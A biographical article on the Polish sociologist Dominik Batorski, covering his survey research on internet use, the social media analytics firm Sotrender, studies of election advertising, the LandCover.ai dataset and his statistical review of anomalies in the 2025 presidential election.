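# Dominik Batorski: Polish sociologist, data scientist and adviser on digital policy

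## Education, the University of Warsaw and survey research

Dominik Batorski is a Polish sociologist and data scientist. He is an assistant professor at the University of Warsaw's Interdisciplinary Centre for Mathematical and Computational Modelling (ICM), and chief scientist and co-founder of Sotrender, a company that analyses social media. According to his ICM profile, he has chaired the council of the polling institute CBOS since 2024, and in 2026 he joined both the European Social Survey's Methods Advisory Board and the Future Council, which advises the Polish prime minister on technology and growth. Much of his research is about how people use digital technology and how reliable the data about it are.

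### Degrees and early posts

Batorski has a doctorate and a habilitation, the Polish degree above the doctorate, written "dr hab." before a name and translated by ICM as DSc. His ICM profile does not give the year, awarding institution or subject of either degree. He probably received the habilitation between 2010, when the acknowledgements in the World Internet Project's report on Poland gave his title as "dr", and September 2021, when the minutes of the University of Warsaw's sociology council gave it as "dr hab."

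*Internet a nierówności społeczne* ("The internet and social inequalities"; Batorski, 2005) gives Batorski's affiliation as the University of Warsaw's Institute for Social Studies. A year later, when he wrote *Prowadzenie badań przez Internet* ("Conducting research through the internet"; Batorski and Olcoń-Kubicka, 2006) with Olcoń-Kubicka, he was at the Institute of Sociology. He received the Foundation for Polish Science's START scholarship in 2006 and again in 2007. By November 2007 he listed two affiliations, the Institute of Sociology and ICM.

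In September 2021 the committee preparing the university's research evaluation in sociology elected Batorski its chair. He presented the results for 2017–2021 to the council, according to minutes from the University of Warsaw (2022).

### A sociologist at a modelling centre

ICM does mathematical and computer modelling across subjects, and Batorski is the contact for its Computational Social Science Lab. Computational social science is the study of society with large datasets, statistical models and simulation. The mathematics of a network is much the same whether its points are molecules or colleagues, but a sociologist has to decide what counts as a tie between two colleagues and whether the data measure it.

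The lab's topics, as listed by ICM UW, include competition and collaboration in science, quantitative studies of law and the courts, the causes and effects of people's use of communication technology, and how the structure of online networks affects which news people read. Its methods include agent-based modelling, in which a researcher writes rules for many simulated individuals, lets them interact and observes the patterns that result. Batorski reviewed a doctoral thesis by Jan Majewski that used such a model to study how gossip affects reputation and cooperation in organisations. In the review, *Recenzja rozprawy doktorskiej mgr. Jana Majewskiego*, he remarked that researchers do not often attempt to model social processes.

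Batorski gave a talk titled "Complex social networks and the diffusion of innovations" at a 2007 symposium on physics in economics and the social sciences. The diffusion of innovations is the spread of new products or practices through a population. If people adopt things partly because their acquaintances have, the speed of the spread depends on who knows whom. For example, if everyone waits until a third of their friends have a new device, a close circle of friends may hold out for years and then switch almost together, and a few ties between circles can determine whether the device spreads further.

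Batorski also wrote about such networks in *Internet a usieciowienie relacji społecznych* ("The internet and the networking of social relations"). He wrote that sociologists agree that social ties are changing but disagree about how. Manuel Castells and Barry Wellman, two leading theorists of the internet and society, describe a move from group-based communities to loose, extensive networks of contacts, a view that Howard Rheingold and Michel Maffesoli do not share. Batorski also helped to establish the sociology of the internet in Polish journals. In 2007, he and Olechnicki published an introduction to the field, *Wprowadzenie do socjologii Internetu*, in *Studia Socjologiczne*.

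### Who was online in 2003

In the 2005 article on inequality, Batorski argued that the internet modified existing social processes more than it created new ones. Early optimists had expected cheap information to help poor people find education and better jobs. Sceptics thought people with money and schooling would benefit more, because they would get online sooner, on faster connections, and with more friends to help them. Batorski considered both positions too extreme, and typical of the period when nobody yet knows much about a technology.

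His evidence came from Social Diagnosis (*Diagnoza Społeczna*), a repeated survey of Polish households. In March 2003 it covered a representative sample of 4,077 households and 9,845 of their members aged 16 or over. About a quarter of these people used the internet, and just under 20 percent had done so in the past week. Internet use varied widely between groups.

| Group, March 2003 | Used the internet (%) |
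|---|---|
| Everyone aged 16 and over | 24.7 |
| Aged 16–24 | 58.9 |
| Aged 60 and over | 1.5 |
| Higher education* | 59.6 |
| Primary education* | 1.2 |
| Pupils and students | 73.7 |
| Cities of more than 500,000 | 40.1 |
| Villages | 13.9 |
| Farmers | 5.0 |

*Not counting people still in education.

The gap between men and women was small by comparison (25.9 against 23.5 percent), although male users spent over seven and a half hours a week online, compared with five for female users. Home access also rose with income. Among the richest quarter of households, 25 percent had a connection, compared with 6.6 percent among the poorest. But Batorski noted that education mattered much more than income, in Poland as in other countries.

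Three quarters of Poles stayed offline, partly because they lacked equipment. But even among households that owned a computer, only half had connected it to the internet, and in villages fewer than four in ten had. Batorski borrowed a scheme from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Eszter Hargittai, who had argued that people can also be at a disadvantage in how freely they can use a connection, what they do with it, how well they can operate it, and whether they have anyone to turn to for help. Only 27 percent of computer users, or roughly one adult in ten, rated their own skills as good or very good. Language was another obstacle, because most of the web was in English and the Polish part had little on specialist subjects.

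The point about help connects this work with the diffusion of innovations, because people mostly learn about computers from other people. Where few neighbours or relatives are online, a newcomer has nobody to ask which computer to buy or how to fix it, and even those who have a connection learn less. Low use in a village therefore helps to keep use low. Batorski took this plausible mechanism from research by Eric Fong and colleagues, but a survey from a single month cannot confirm it, since it shows only that villages had both fewer users and less skilled ones. He also recognised that poor skills could be either a cause or a result of rarely going online.

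Batorski divided online activities into those likely to improve a person's prospects (email, finding material for work or study, banking) and entertainment (games and chat rooms). The article's most ambitious claim is that better-educated users did more of the first and less of the second, so the internet helped most those who were already doing well. The evidence for the difference in use is solid. In the week before the survey, 61.5 percent of users with higher education had used email, against 27.5 percent of those with basic vocational schooling.

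The evidence for the second half is weaker. Among users with only primary education, 28.6 percent used chat rooms, but so few people in that category were online that the figure must come from roughly two dozen respondents. Among everyone else who had left education, chat use varied little, from 12.1 percent for those with vocational schooling to 10.3 percent for those with higher education. Online gaming fell more clearly with education, from 11.5 to 5.6 percent. Chatting may also have helped people's prospects, since the same article lists social contacts among the internet's main benefits.

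Batorski expected the gaps in access to close slowly as more people went online, making differences in quality and skill matter more. By April 2014, 63 percent of Polish adults used the internet at least once a week, according to CBOS's *Internauci 2014* (2014), roughly three times the share that had gone online in the week before the 2003 survey. He received the InfoStat award for Social Diagnosis in 2008 and the Silver Cross of Merit, a state decoration, in 2009.

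### Knowledge workers

Batorski later worked with Aleksandra Wilczyńska and Joan Torrent-Sellens of the Open University of Catalonia, using the survey data to study job satisfaction among knowledge workers, broadly managers, professionals and technical staff who work with information. Poland was a good place for the study because around 27 percent of its employees had temporary contracts, about twice the European Union average, and most of them had taken these contracts because they could not find a permanent job.

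The ICM UW profile lists a first article by the three, dated 2016. In it they measured job insecurity with three survey items: an insecure source of income, too many duties to cope with, and unjust treatment at work. Insecurity in this sense was the strongest influence on job satisfaction for all employees. It reduced satisfaction more among people on flexible contracts than among permanent staff, and knowledge workers' satisfaction depended on security more than other employees' did.

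In a second article, *Job Satisfaction of Knowledge Workers*, Wilczyńska, Batorski and Torrent-Sellens (2017) looked at unfair treatment alone. They combined the 2009, 2011 and 2013 rounds of Social Diagnosis, for a total of 23,942 observations, 5,049 of them from knowledge workers. To count as a knowledge worker, a person had to work in one of the top three occupational groups, have a degree, and use the internet to collect material for work or study. They left out farm workers and employers. They measured unfairness with a question on whether others at work had treated the respondent unfairly in recent months, and about half of all workers answered yes.

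The team then estimated separate logistic models for knowledge workers and for other workers, to measure how much each factor multiplied the odds of being satisfied when pay, age, sex, schooling and working hours were held constant. In 2009, unfair treatment multiplied those odds by 0.27 for knowledge workers on permanent contracts and by about 0.47 for those on temporary contracts. If 60 percent of fairly treated people in each group were satisfied, the model would predict satisfaction among 29 percent of unfairly treated permanent staff and 41 percent of unfairly treated temporary staff. Among other workers the multiplier was 0.32, and it did not differ significantly by type of contract.

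Wilczyńska and colleagues attributed the result to the short duration of temporary jobs. A person who will soon leave has less reason to mind an unpleasant boss, and a knowledge worker can expect to find another job. Other temporary workers lack that assurance, and they were less satisfied than permanent staff even when nobody had treated them unfairly.

Unfair treatment was the strongest factor in both models, so its link with dissatisfaction is beyond reasonable doubt here. The finding about temporary contracts deserves more caution because it rests on one coefficient for 2009, 0.547, with a standard error of 0.243. The 2011 estimate was 0.384 lower, at 0.163, which is close to no effect. The change was not statistically significant, and the team took this as a sign that the results held across the years, but with a standard error of 0.340 the test could hardly have detected a real change.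 The team also expected unfairness to hurt knowledge workers more than others, but this found little support, because the gap between the two coefficients for 2009 (−1.301 and −1.143) is well within the margin of error.

Some of the difficulty lies in the measures. Respondents rated their satisfaction on a six-point scale, which the team split in two, counting "quite satisfied" as not satisfied. In 2009 nearly 39 percent of workers gave that answer and only 15 percent chose any of the three negative ones, so the models mostly separate contented people from mildly contented people. The team also acknowledged that the unfairness question might pick up complaints about pay or procedures along with rude treatment. The 2016 article had used unjust treatment as a measure of a kind of job insecurity, and there flexible workers appeared more vulnerable, not less. The two findings are not strictly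 incompatible, but they are a reason for caution about what either article says the answer measures.

The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Someone who dislikes a job for other reasons may be quicker to see unfairness in it, and both answers come from the same person in the same questionnaire. Social Diagnosis is a panel study that returns to many of the same people, so the team could have checked whether satisfaction fell after unfair treatment began. Instead, they treated each person's answers in different years as separate cases. They also had to drop 9,549 incomplete cases, more than a quarter of the total, mainly because many people would not state their income.

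*Precarious Knowledge Work?*, a third article, published in 2020, examined what makes a job feel insecure. ICM lists Batorski as its second author, although the University of Warsaw's repository names only his two colleagues, Torrent-Sellens and Wilczyńska. The article reported that in occupations with low unemployment, temporary knowledge workers did not feel significantly less secure than permanent staff. High unemployment in an occupation made temporary workers feel more insecure, but not permanent ones. This fits the earlier argument that a temporary contract matters less to people who can easily find another.

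### Questionnaires and digital traces

Batorski was considering alternatives to the questionnaire well before these articles. In their 2006 paper on online research, Batorski and Olcoń-Kubicka pointed out that every move and statement an internet user makes leaves an entry in a log, and that researchers could learn a great deal from such databases. Social scientists now call these records of posts, reactions and clicks digital traces. They appeal to researchers who have worked with self-reports because they do not depend on a respondent's memory or wish to make a good impression. They also raise an ethical problem that surveys do not, because the people recorded have usually not agreed to take part.

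The harder problem was determining whom the data represented. A study can be representative, and its accuracy calculated, only if participants are selected at random and the researcher knows each person's chance of entering the sample. Internet users were far from a random sample of Poles. In the 2005 round of Social Diagnosis, people aged 16 to 24 made up 17 percent of the population but 36 percent of internet users, while people aged 60 and over made up 21 percent of the population but 2.4 percent of users. Even with a complete record of activity on the Polish internet that year, a researcher would have learned almost nothing about older people.

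## Sotrender, social media data and machine learning

Batorski later co-founded Sotrender, which sells software and research on how people respond to brands, institutions and politicians on social media. Sotrender (2019) named two founders from the University of Warsaw: Batorski, whose field included social networks, and Jan Zając, a psychologist of the internet who became chief executive. Sotrender's 2014 team page also lists Paweł Kucharski as founder and chief technology officer.

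In an interview published by Sotrender, Zając said that the three founders met while they were working on doctorates in the social sciences and building tools to collect and analyse data on online behaviour. Batorski received his doctorate in sociology in 2004, according to the author's note in a 2018 article he wrote with Grzywińska. The founders' first company was a data consultancy. Zając enjoyed the work but found it hard to scale, so the founders decided to build software for people who were not analysts. They chose social media because companies were spending more on marketing there and often lacked precise data on whether it worked.

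Sources disagree about the founding dates. Zając's profile on the course directory Coursalytics dates the consultancy, SmartNet Research & Solutions, to 2008 and Sotrender to 2011. Sotrender gives 2010 as its start and describes itself as the core business of a company called Smartnet. Zonebourse's *Dominik Maria Batorski*, an entry in an investor database, names all three men as founders of SmartNet and dates it to 2011. Perhaps the consultancy came first, followed by the software in 2010 and the limited company in 2011, but none of these sources is an official register.

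### How Sotrender measures engagement

According to Sotrender's *Research & Strategic Consulting*, the firm has collected more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of historical data from sites including Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, LinkedIn, TikTok and Telegram. Its software then combines counts of user activity into a score. The Facebook score, called the Interactivity Index, gives a like 1 point, a comment 4, a text post 8, a multimedia post 12 and a share 16. Likes count least because people give them most readily.

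To compare accounts of different sizes, the software divides the fans' score by the number of fans and multiplies by 1,000. For example, a page with 200,000 fans that receives 1,000 likes, 100 comments and 50 shares would score 1,000 + 400 + 800 = 2,200, or 11 per thousand fans. A page with 10,000 fans that receives 150 likes, 20 comments and 10 shares would score only 390, but 39 per thousand, so its fans are much more active.

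The firm set the weights by its own judgement, and rankings can depend on them. A post with 100 likes and 60 shares narrowly beats one with 1,000 likes and no shares, but it would lose clearly if a share were worth 10 points. An angry comment counts as much as a friendly one. Scores from different platforms are not comparable, since a comment is worth 8 points on Instagram. On Twitter, Sotrender (2014) gave 8 points for each of the account holder's own tweets, so a brand could raise its score by posting more.

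Facebook gives page owners separate counts of reactions, comments, shares and clicks. Sotrender adds the single index, and clients can also buy comparisons with competitors, sentiment analysis (sorting posts by the emotion they express) and custom research. Some clients receive an interactive dashboard that combines several data sources. Its customers include Decathlon, UNICEF, the University of Warsaw and NASK, a state research institute for networks and cybersecurity. Sotrender's *Research for academia & public institutions* reports over 120 projects for such institutions in 34 countries.

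### The research team

Sotrender's *R&D Team* (2019) says that in the early years Batorski was the only person at the firm who did research full time, and that he "served as Chief Scientist at the time". He also had a university post, so "full time" presumably describes his work within the firm. "At the time" suggests that he had given up the title by 2019, but Sotrender listed him as Chief Scientist in March and September 2026, so he either returned to the post or never left it.

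The firm later set up a separate research team, helped by a grant from the National Centre for Research and Development, a Polish state funding agency. The firm had come first in the agency's February 2018 competition and planned a 30-month project starting that summer. The project aimed to build software that would use language processing, image recognition and forecasting to help marketing agencies and online shops write and plan their posts. The software would extend an existing feature that gave users tips.

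The 2019 post describes plans, not results. That May, Zając gave a talk on the team's work, listed in Infoshare's *Jan Zajac*, with a title about why the robot apocalypse had been postponed. He was bolder in the later interview, where, as chief executive talking about his own product, he said that the firm had already automated a junior analyst's job and would soon be able to automate that of a head of social media.

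### The public sphere on Facebook

The firm pointed out in 2019 that universities can rarely gather as much data as companies. Batorski worked in both, and some of his academic research used the same kind of data. In *Three dimensions of the public sphere on Facebook*, Batorski and Grzywińska (2018) studied everyone active on the Facebook pages of Polish parties and politicians during two four-month periods, one in 2013, a year with no national election, and one in 2015, a year with presidential and parliamentary elections.

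They took their three dimensions from the media scholar Peter Dahlgren. The structural dimension concerns who takes part. They found that only a small fraction of Facebook users joined political discussions on these pages, although more did so during campaigns. The representational dimension concerns who gets attention. The parties that were prominent in traditional media also attracted the most active fans, despite some people's hopes that social media would give a voice to politicians whom newspapers and television ignored. However, groups outside parliament did somewhat better on Facebook than their media coverage would predict.

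On the interactional dimension (who talks to whom), users formed politically uniform clusters. Batorski and Grzywińska took this as support for the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of "echo chambers", in which people hear mainly from those who agree with them. The divisions were smaller when many more users took part, but the two researchers attributed most of the links between camps to the election campaign.

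Recording every active user avoids the sampling problem that Batorski raised in 2006, at least for the people on these pages. The evidence for echo chambers is weaker, because a party's page naturally attracts its supporters. Someone who reads both sides but comments on only one also looks the same in the data as someone who reads only one. Two periods are too few to separate the effect of a campaign from that of Facebook's growth.

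### Two reports on the 2023 elections

In 2023 Batorski worked on two publications for the Stefan Batory Foundation, a Warsaw civil society organisation. He wrote the first, *Media społecznościowe i wybory* ("Social media and elections"), with Krzysztof Izdebski, a lawyer at the foundation. It came out in June, four months before the parliamentary elections. Batorski and Izdebski (2023) argued that online campaigning never stops and that Polish law could not control it. Using Sotrender's data, they reported that between January 2021 and June 2022 an average of almost 16,000 users a day reacted to Facebook posts by the governing party, Law and Justice, and 35,000 to posts by the opposition Civic Platform.

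Batorski and Izdebski were less worried about microtargeting, or sending tailored ads to narrow groups. In the 2019 parliamentary campaign, Facebook identified 17,673 political ads, worth about 4.15 million zlotys, and the main party committees published only a few hundred each. They attributed this to small budgets, European data protection and Facebook's public library of political ads, which opened in Poland in 2019.

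Batorski and Izdebski were more concerned about campaigns to raise turnout, which electoral law does not treat as campaigning for a party. In 2019, women aged 18 to 24 saw such ads almost ten times as often as men aged 35 to 44. One ad, aimed at female students living far from home, urged them not to let "old geezers" choose their future and showed Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of Law and Justice, beside two clergymen. They wanted oversight of accounts with audiences as large as those of traditional media, but thought it neither possible nor desirable to police every user.

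The second publication, *Obraz kampanii w mediach społecznościowych* ("A picture of the campaign on social media") (Batorski, Rudź and colleagues, 2023), was a series of reports that followed the campaign itself. It was based on the ad records that Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, make public. The final report covered nearly 31,000 ads from 8 August to 13 October 2023. Fewer than 10 percent of those on Facebook and Instagram were aimed at groups of 10,000 people or fewer, and Batorski and colleagues called microtargeting a myth.

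This is good evidence that parties seldom asked for tiny audiences. It is weaker evidence of who saw the ads, because Meta's algorithm selects which members of a target group see them, as Batorski and Izdebski had pointed out in June. The audience that the far-right Confederation reached on Meta, for example, was 72 percent male.

The report's headline totals are unreliable. It gives the number of ad views as "2 bln 300 mld", Polish for 2.3 trillion, but the figures in its chart add up to 2.3 billion. It also says that each eligible voter saw election ads almost 800 times on average, but 2.3 billion views among some 29 million voters is about 80 each.

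Even 2.3 billion is probably too high. A summary table in the same report gives 1.9 billion views and spending of 16.2 million zlotys, while the text gives about 20 million zlotys. The difference comes from the figures for Meta, which are 10.5 million zlotys in the text and 6.6 million in the appendix. The most likely explanation is that the higher totals count an ad twice if it ran on both Facebook and Instagram. For most committees, the chart's figure for views on Facebook alone is almost as large as the appendix's figure for Facebook and Instagram together.

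The foundation was open about Sotrender's part in the series. Its president wrote in the first report that the firm's analysts prepared and supplied the data, and the final report credits Sotrender with the analysis. The author notes list Aleksander Winciorek as head of the firm's analysis department and Magdalena Rudź and Robert Woźniak as working there. Batorski's note mentions his university post but not the company. The June report had called him a co-founder and board member of Sotrender, but someone who read only the series would not have learned this.

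The omission matters a little because the series recommended that platforms publish more data in standard formats, which would help a firm that sells analysis of such data. But the recommendation is sensible on other grounds, and outsiders can check the ad figures against public records. Fundacja Batorego's *Obraz kampanii prezydenckiej* (2025), on the presidential campaign, again names Sotrender as the foundation's partner. A later report from the foundation lists the people who wrote that year's earlier instalments, and Batorski is not among them.

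### What platform data miss

By 2022 Facebook had over 26 million users in Poland, so its users were far closer to the whole population than internet users had been in 2005. But platform data mostly show what people do in public, and most people's public activity on social media involves little politics. According to Eurostat figures cited by Batorski and Izdebski, 12 percent of Poles said in 2022 that they expressed opinions on public affairs on social media. The other 88 percent include non-users and people who read without reacting.

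The most active users are not typical voters either. During the 2023 campaign, Confederation's own posts drew more engagement than those of Law and Justice and Civic Coalition combined, yet it won 18 of the 460 seats in the lower house.

Sotrender also cannot count how often people forward an Instagram post by direct message, because Instagram does not release that information. Batorski and Izdebski noted that data on Facebook groups were unavailable too, and that video, which was growing fast, was much harder to analyse than text. Google did not release the content of political ads, so the campaign reports could sort only Meta's ads by topic, using keywords in the accompanying text. An ad whose message was entirely in its video could easily end up in no category.

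Platforms also decide what outsiders can see, and can change this at any time. Facebook's ad library made the studies of the 2019 and 2023 campaigns possible, but there is no equivalent record for 2015. Sotrender has withdrawn Twitter analysis from its standard product and offers it only as a custom report. In January 2022 Facebook removed Confederation's page, which had over 620,000 followers, so a chart of the party's engagement would show a collapse unrelated to its popularity.

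Even the published figures are approximate. Platforms gave spending in ranges, so Batorski and his colleagues used the midpoints. YouTube labelled its most popular ads only as having more than 10 million views. Google's database and website gave different totals for what should have been the same ads.

### LandCover.ai

Batorski has also worked on machine learning with data unrelated to social media. *LandCover.ai* (Boguszewski, Batorski and colleagues, 2020) presents a set of labelled aerial photographs of rural Poland. ICM lists it as a 2021 conference paper. Of Batorski's four co-authors, three worked at the software company Linux Polska and one at the state agency that pays farm subsidies. Such agencies need to know when a building or a wood has appeared on subsidised land, and checking the whole country by eye took months and had an average error rate above 30 percent.

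The team chose 41 photographs covering 216 square kilometres, taken between 2015 and 2018 in different seasons and light. Each pixel covers a square of ground 25 or 50 centimetres wide. People outlined every building, wood, body of water and road by hand, and a second person reviewed each finished tile.

The team then cut the photographs into 10,674 small squares and used 70 percent for training, 15 percent for tuning and 15 percent for testing. They made nine altered copies of each training square, changing features such as colour, contrast or orientation to imitate other flights and seasons. The model was DeepLabv3+, then a leading neural network for labelling each pixel in an image. The team started with a version already trained on street scenes and trained it further on a single graphics card.

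They scored it by intersection over union, which is the area that both the model and the human labels assign to a class, divided by the area that either assigns to it. If the model marks 100 pixels as road, the labels mark 100, and 80 of these overlap, the score is 80/120, or 67 percent.

| Class | Area labelled (km²) | Best model's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 1.85 | 79.74 |
| Woodland | 72.02 | 91.46 |
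| Water | 13.15 | 94.39 |
| Roads | 3.50 | 68.74 |
| Everything else | 125.75 | 93.45 |

The average rose from 81.81 percent for the basic model to 84.09 when the network kept a finer internal map of the image, and to 85.56 with the altered copies. Roads and buildings scored lowest because trees sometimes hide them and because they are so narrow or small that an error of a pixel or two at the edge affects much of their area.

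These scores probably overstate the model's performance. The team shuffled the squares before dividing them into training and test sets, so many test squares came from the same photographs as training squares, often right beside them. A fairer test for a national agency would have used photographs entirely excluded from training. Other researchers later used the images in *A Self-Supervised Approach to Land Cover Segmentation* (2023) to train a model without the hand-drawn labels.

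## Opinion polls and the check of the 2025 presidential vote

Surveys and social media records leave some people out, but official election results cover every vote, so the main question is whether each polling station counted and reported its votes correctly. In June 2025 Poland was divided over this question. Karol Nawrocki, supported by the opposition party Law and Justice, had won the second round of the presidential election on 1 June with 10,606,877 votes, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish prosecutors to review results from nearly 300 polling stations* (2025). Rafał Trzaskowski, the mayor of Warsaw and candidate of the governing Civic Coalition, received 10,237,286, or 369,591 fewer. Polish media soon found stations that appeared to have credited votes to the wrong candidate. The Supreme Court received 55,274 complaints, of which 49,527 were identical, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk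 suggested that a full recount might be necessary.

On 18 June, Batorski published an article whose title means "Election anomalies? Probably not". He then worked on a fuller study with Jarosław Flis, a sociologist at the Jagiellonian University, and Piotr Szulc, a mathematician who specialises in statistics and machine learning. The Stefan Batory Foundation, which had also published his 2023 reports on social media and elections, released the study at the end of June.

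### Predicting the second round

In *Fałszerstwa czy fałszywe alarmy?* ("Fraud or false alarms?"), Batorski, Flis and Szulc (2025) relied on the fact that most people's political views do not change in two weeks. If voters at a polling station favoured Trzaskowski and other centrist or left-wing candidates in the first round on 18 May, most of them should have chosen Trzaskowski on 1 June. A station where they apparently did not is worth checking.

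The team dropped 2,328 stations in places such as hospitals, care homes, prisons and foreign countries, where people vote differently, and 216 stations with fewer than 100 valid votes. Next they fitted a preliminary model and removed the stations that lay furthest from its predictions or influenced it unusually strongly. Badly wrong results could otherwise have distorted the pattern used to detect them. They fitted the final model to the remaining stations and used it to check all the permanent ones, including those they had just removed.

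They reported 29,599 stations in the final model. This is probably the number before the second removal, because subtracting the special and very small stations from the 32,144 in the official results file leaves 29,600. If this is an error, it makes little difference to the results.

The model is a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. The inputs were the first-round votes for each candidate, the change in the number of voters, and the number of new certificates, which allow people to vote away from home. Suppose that a station gave Trzaskowski 300 votes in the first round, Nawrocki 250, the far-right candidate Sławomir Mentzen 100 and the centrist Szymon Hołownia 50, and that the number of voters and certificates did not change. The published coefficients then give this prediction:

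| First-round votes | Coefficient for Trzaskowski | Votes | Coefficient for Nawrocki | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trzaskowski, 300 | 1.10 | 330.0 | −0.10 | −30.0 |
| Nawrocki, 250 | −0.11 | −27.5 | 1.11 | 277.5 |
| Mentzen, 100 | 0.13 | 13.0 | 0.87 | 87.0 |
| Hołownia, 50 | 0.96 | 48.0 | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| Constant | | −1.8 | | 1.8 |
| **Predicted result** | | **362** | | **338** |

The coefficients describe polling stations rather than individual voters. For Mentzen and Hołownia, they are roughly the share of each candidate's voters who went to Trzaskowski or Nawrocki. Trzaskowski's own coefficient can't be read this way, because he can't have kept 110 percent of his voters. A figure above 1 probably means that where Trzaskowski was popular, other candidates' voters also leaned towards him more than elsewhere.

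The models accounted for 99.86 percent of the variation in Trzaskowski's votes between stations and 99.68 percent in Nawrocki's. These figures are high partly because both men received more votes at a station with 2,000 voters than at one with 200. The two models' predictions always add up to the number of votes cast, so if one man's result is 100 votes below the prediction, the other's is 100 above it.

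### The 138 outliers

An outlier is a result much further from a model's prediction than ordinary variation would explain. In the public debate, most people said "anomaly" instead. Kniaź, an editor at the Polish Information Processing Society, pointed out that data analysts usually prefer "outlier", because "anomaly" suggests that a different process produced the figure. Batorski and colleagues used both words but stressed that an anomaly is not the same as fraud.

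They set the threshold at three standard deviations, where one standard deviation measures the typical prediction error. The smallest deviation on their list is 57 votes, so one standard deviation must have been about 19 votes.

The largest outlier was station 95 in Kraków. It reported 540 votes for Trzaskowski and 1,132 for Nawrocki, while the model predicted 1,133 and 539. If the two totals are swapped, the prediction is off by one vote for each candidate. The first round also pointed to a swap, since Trzaskowski had won it there by 550 votes to 218, according to Radio Kraków's *Wyborcze cuda w komisji nr 95*. Radio Kraków's *W 7 z 10 komisji obwodowych doszło do zamiany głosów* reported that a court recount confirmed the swap.

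The second largest outlier, at a station in Magnuszew, was in Trzaskowski's favour. The station reported 467 votes for him and 193 for Nawrocki, against a prediction of 192 and 468. Trzaskowski did better than predicted at 89 of the 138 stations, by a total of 7,727 votes, and Nawrocki did better than predicted at the other 49, by a total of 5,512.

Neither total is an estimate of miscounted votes. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution, about 0.27 percent of stations should be more than three standard deviations off by chance. The team put this at about 86 stations, so most of the 138 could be false alarms. One false alarm was in Tarnów, where the model's prediction was 100 votes off but a recount found no mistake.

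The false alarms may also explain why more of the outliers favoured Trzaskowski. The same threshold of about 57 votes applied to stations of every size, and the largest stations are mostly in cities, where Trzaskowski was strong. One station in Poznań was listed as an outlier with 3,126 votes for Trzaskowski, 3 percent more than the predicted 3,027. Several other outliers were in holiday resorts such as Jastarnia and Zakopane, where visitors may have changed the electorate between rounds by more than the certificate figures showed.

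The team also tried a stricter test, Tukey's rule, which sets its limits by the spread of the middle half of the errors. It flagged 661 stations where Nawrocki might have gained a total of 26,442 votes, and 668 where Trzaskowski might have gained 28,583. Even if every deviation in Nawrocki's favour were a mistake and none in Trzaskowski's were, moving the 26,442 votes back would reduce Nawrocki's lead by about 53,000, or a seventh.

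However, this test casts some doubt on the estimate of 86 false alarms. Tukey's rule would flag about 0.7 percent of stations if the errors were normally distributed, but it flagged over 4 percent. The errors therefore included more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and ordinary variation could have caused more than 86 outliers.

### Other suspicions

Among other claims, the team checked suspicions about committees that had registered for the election, nominated polling station officials and then put up no candidate. The average deviation from the model varied by only one or two votes depending on which committee had nominated the station's chair.

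Others pointed to stations with a turnout of nearly 100 percent as a sign of ballot stuffing. Of the 119 such stations, 64 were in medical facilities, 25 in care homes and 15 abroad, and only ten were ordinary permanent stations. Turnout had also risen slightly more where Trzaskowski won (8.2 percent) than where Nawrocki did (6.7 percent). The share of invalid votes, about 0.9 percent, was the same as in 2020.

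Some critics applied Benford's law, according to which 1 is the first digit of about 30 percent of numbers in many natural datasets and 9 of only about 5 percent. The law works for numbers that range over several orders of magnitude, but most Polish polling stations record between 100 and 1,500 votes. To illustrate the problem, Batorski and colleagues applied the law to the number of registered voters at each station. Those figures also failed the test, although nobody had alleged that they were falsified.

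A more serious challenge came from an analysis on the website defoliator.pl, which also predicted the second-round results from the first. Its author took the flow of votes between candidates from an opinion poll and found about 1,000 suspicious stations, 80 percent of them in Nawrocki's favour. The team replied that a poll can be systematically wrong about some candidates' voters, which would bias the predictions in one direction. This is a good objection, but the team estimated the flows from the disputed results, so any fraud that affected most stations equally would have become part of the normal pattern.

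### Krzysztof Kontek's analysis

Krzysztof Kontek, a statistician who has worked at the Warsaw School of Economics, produced the analysis that attracted the most attention. According to Warsaw Business Journal's *Polish Statistician Flags Election Irregularities in Runoff Vote Analysis*, he identified problems at 1,482 polling stations and estimated a discrepancy of 315,000 to 458,000 votes in Nawrocki's favour. A discrepancy in the upper part of that range would have been enough to change the winner.

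Kontek used postcodes to group nearby stations, usually 10 to 16 at a time, and looked for stations that differed from their neighbours. He used four warning signs: unusually high support for Nawrocki, an unusual rise in Nawrocki's votes between rounds, an unusual fall in Trzaskowski's, and a "flip", meaning that Nawrocki won a station in a group where Trzaskowski was ahead at the median station. The version of the analysis that Batorski's team examined flagged 3,679 stations, or 5,453 (17 percent of those analysed) with looser settings.

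The team objected first that Kontek had searched only for anomalies that helped Nawrocki. If the same search had found as many that helped Trzaskowski, the obvious conclusion would have been that the thresholds were too low. They also rejected the idea that neighbours vote alike. Of two stations in the same Kraków school, for example, one serves an area of older housing and the other a new estate. In the 2023 parliamentary election, Civic Coalition beat Law and Justice by 347 votes to 332 at the first and by 307 to 161 at the second. Some postcodes combine a town with villages in another municipality.

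Their statistical objection was to Kontek's unit of distance, the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a group's stations from the group's median. For normally distributed data this is only about two thirds of a standard deviation, so Kontek's "conservative" threshold of three units is about two standard deviations. About 2 percent of honest stations would exceed it, or almost 700 nationwide. Kontek also applied four tests to each of more than 30,000 stations and counted a station as anomalous if it failed any one of them, without correcting for the number of tests.

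The flip rule produced more than half of the flags. The team gave the example of nine stations where Nawrocki's support was 45, 46, 47, 48, 49, 51, 52, 53 and 54 percent. The median is 49, so Trzaskowski leads in the group. The rule therefore flags all four stations where Nawrocki passed 50 percent. Any closely divided area would give a similar result.

These objections are convincing, and the one about the flip rule is close to decisive. The team's own list also came from testing about 30,000 stations without a correction, but they looked in both directions and estimated how many false alarms to expect. They could also have run Kontek's method on Trzaskowski's results or on an earlier election. In a master's thesis proposal, *Analyzing MAD analysis of Poland's 2025 presidential elections*, Bartoszek (2025) noted that the debate still lacked a comparison with past elections and suggested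 making one. Kontek does not appear to have published a reply to the team's criticisms.

By then the analysis had influenced the government. On 25 June Adam Bodnar, the justice minister and prosecutor general, asked the Supreme Court to have the ballots at 1,472 stations inspected. Notes from Poland (2025) reported that Bodnar's concerns came from the work of Kontek and of Joanna Staniszkis, a mathematician and Civic Coalition councillor, and that Bodnar's office called their method "scientifically verifiable". That is hard to reconcile with what the deputy justice minister, Myrcha (2025), told parliament in October, which was that Kontek's study itself had not been the basis for the request.

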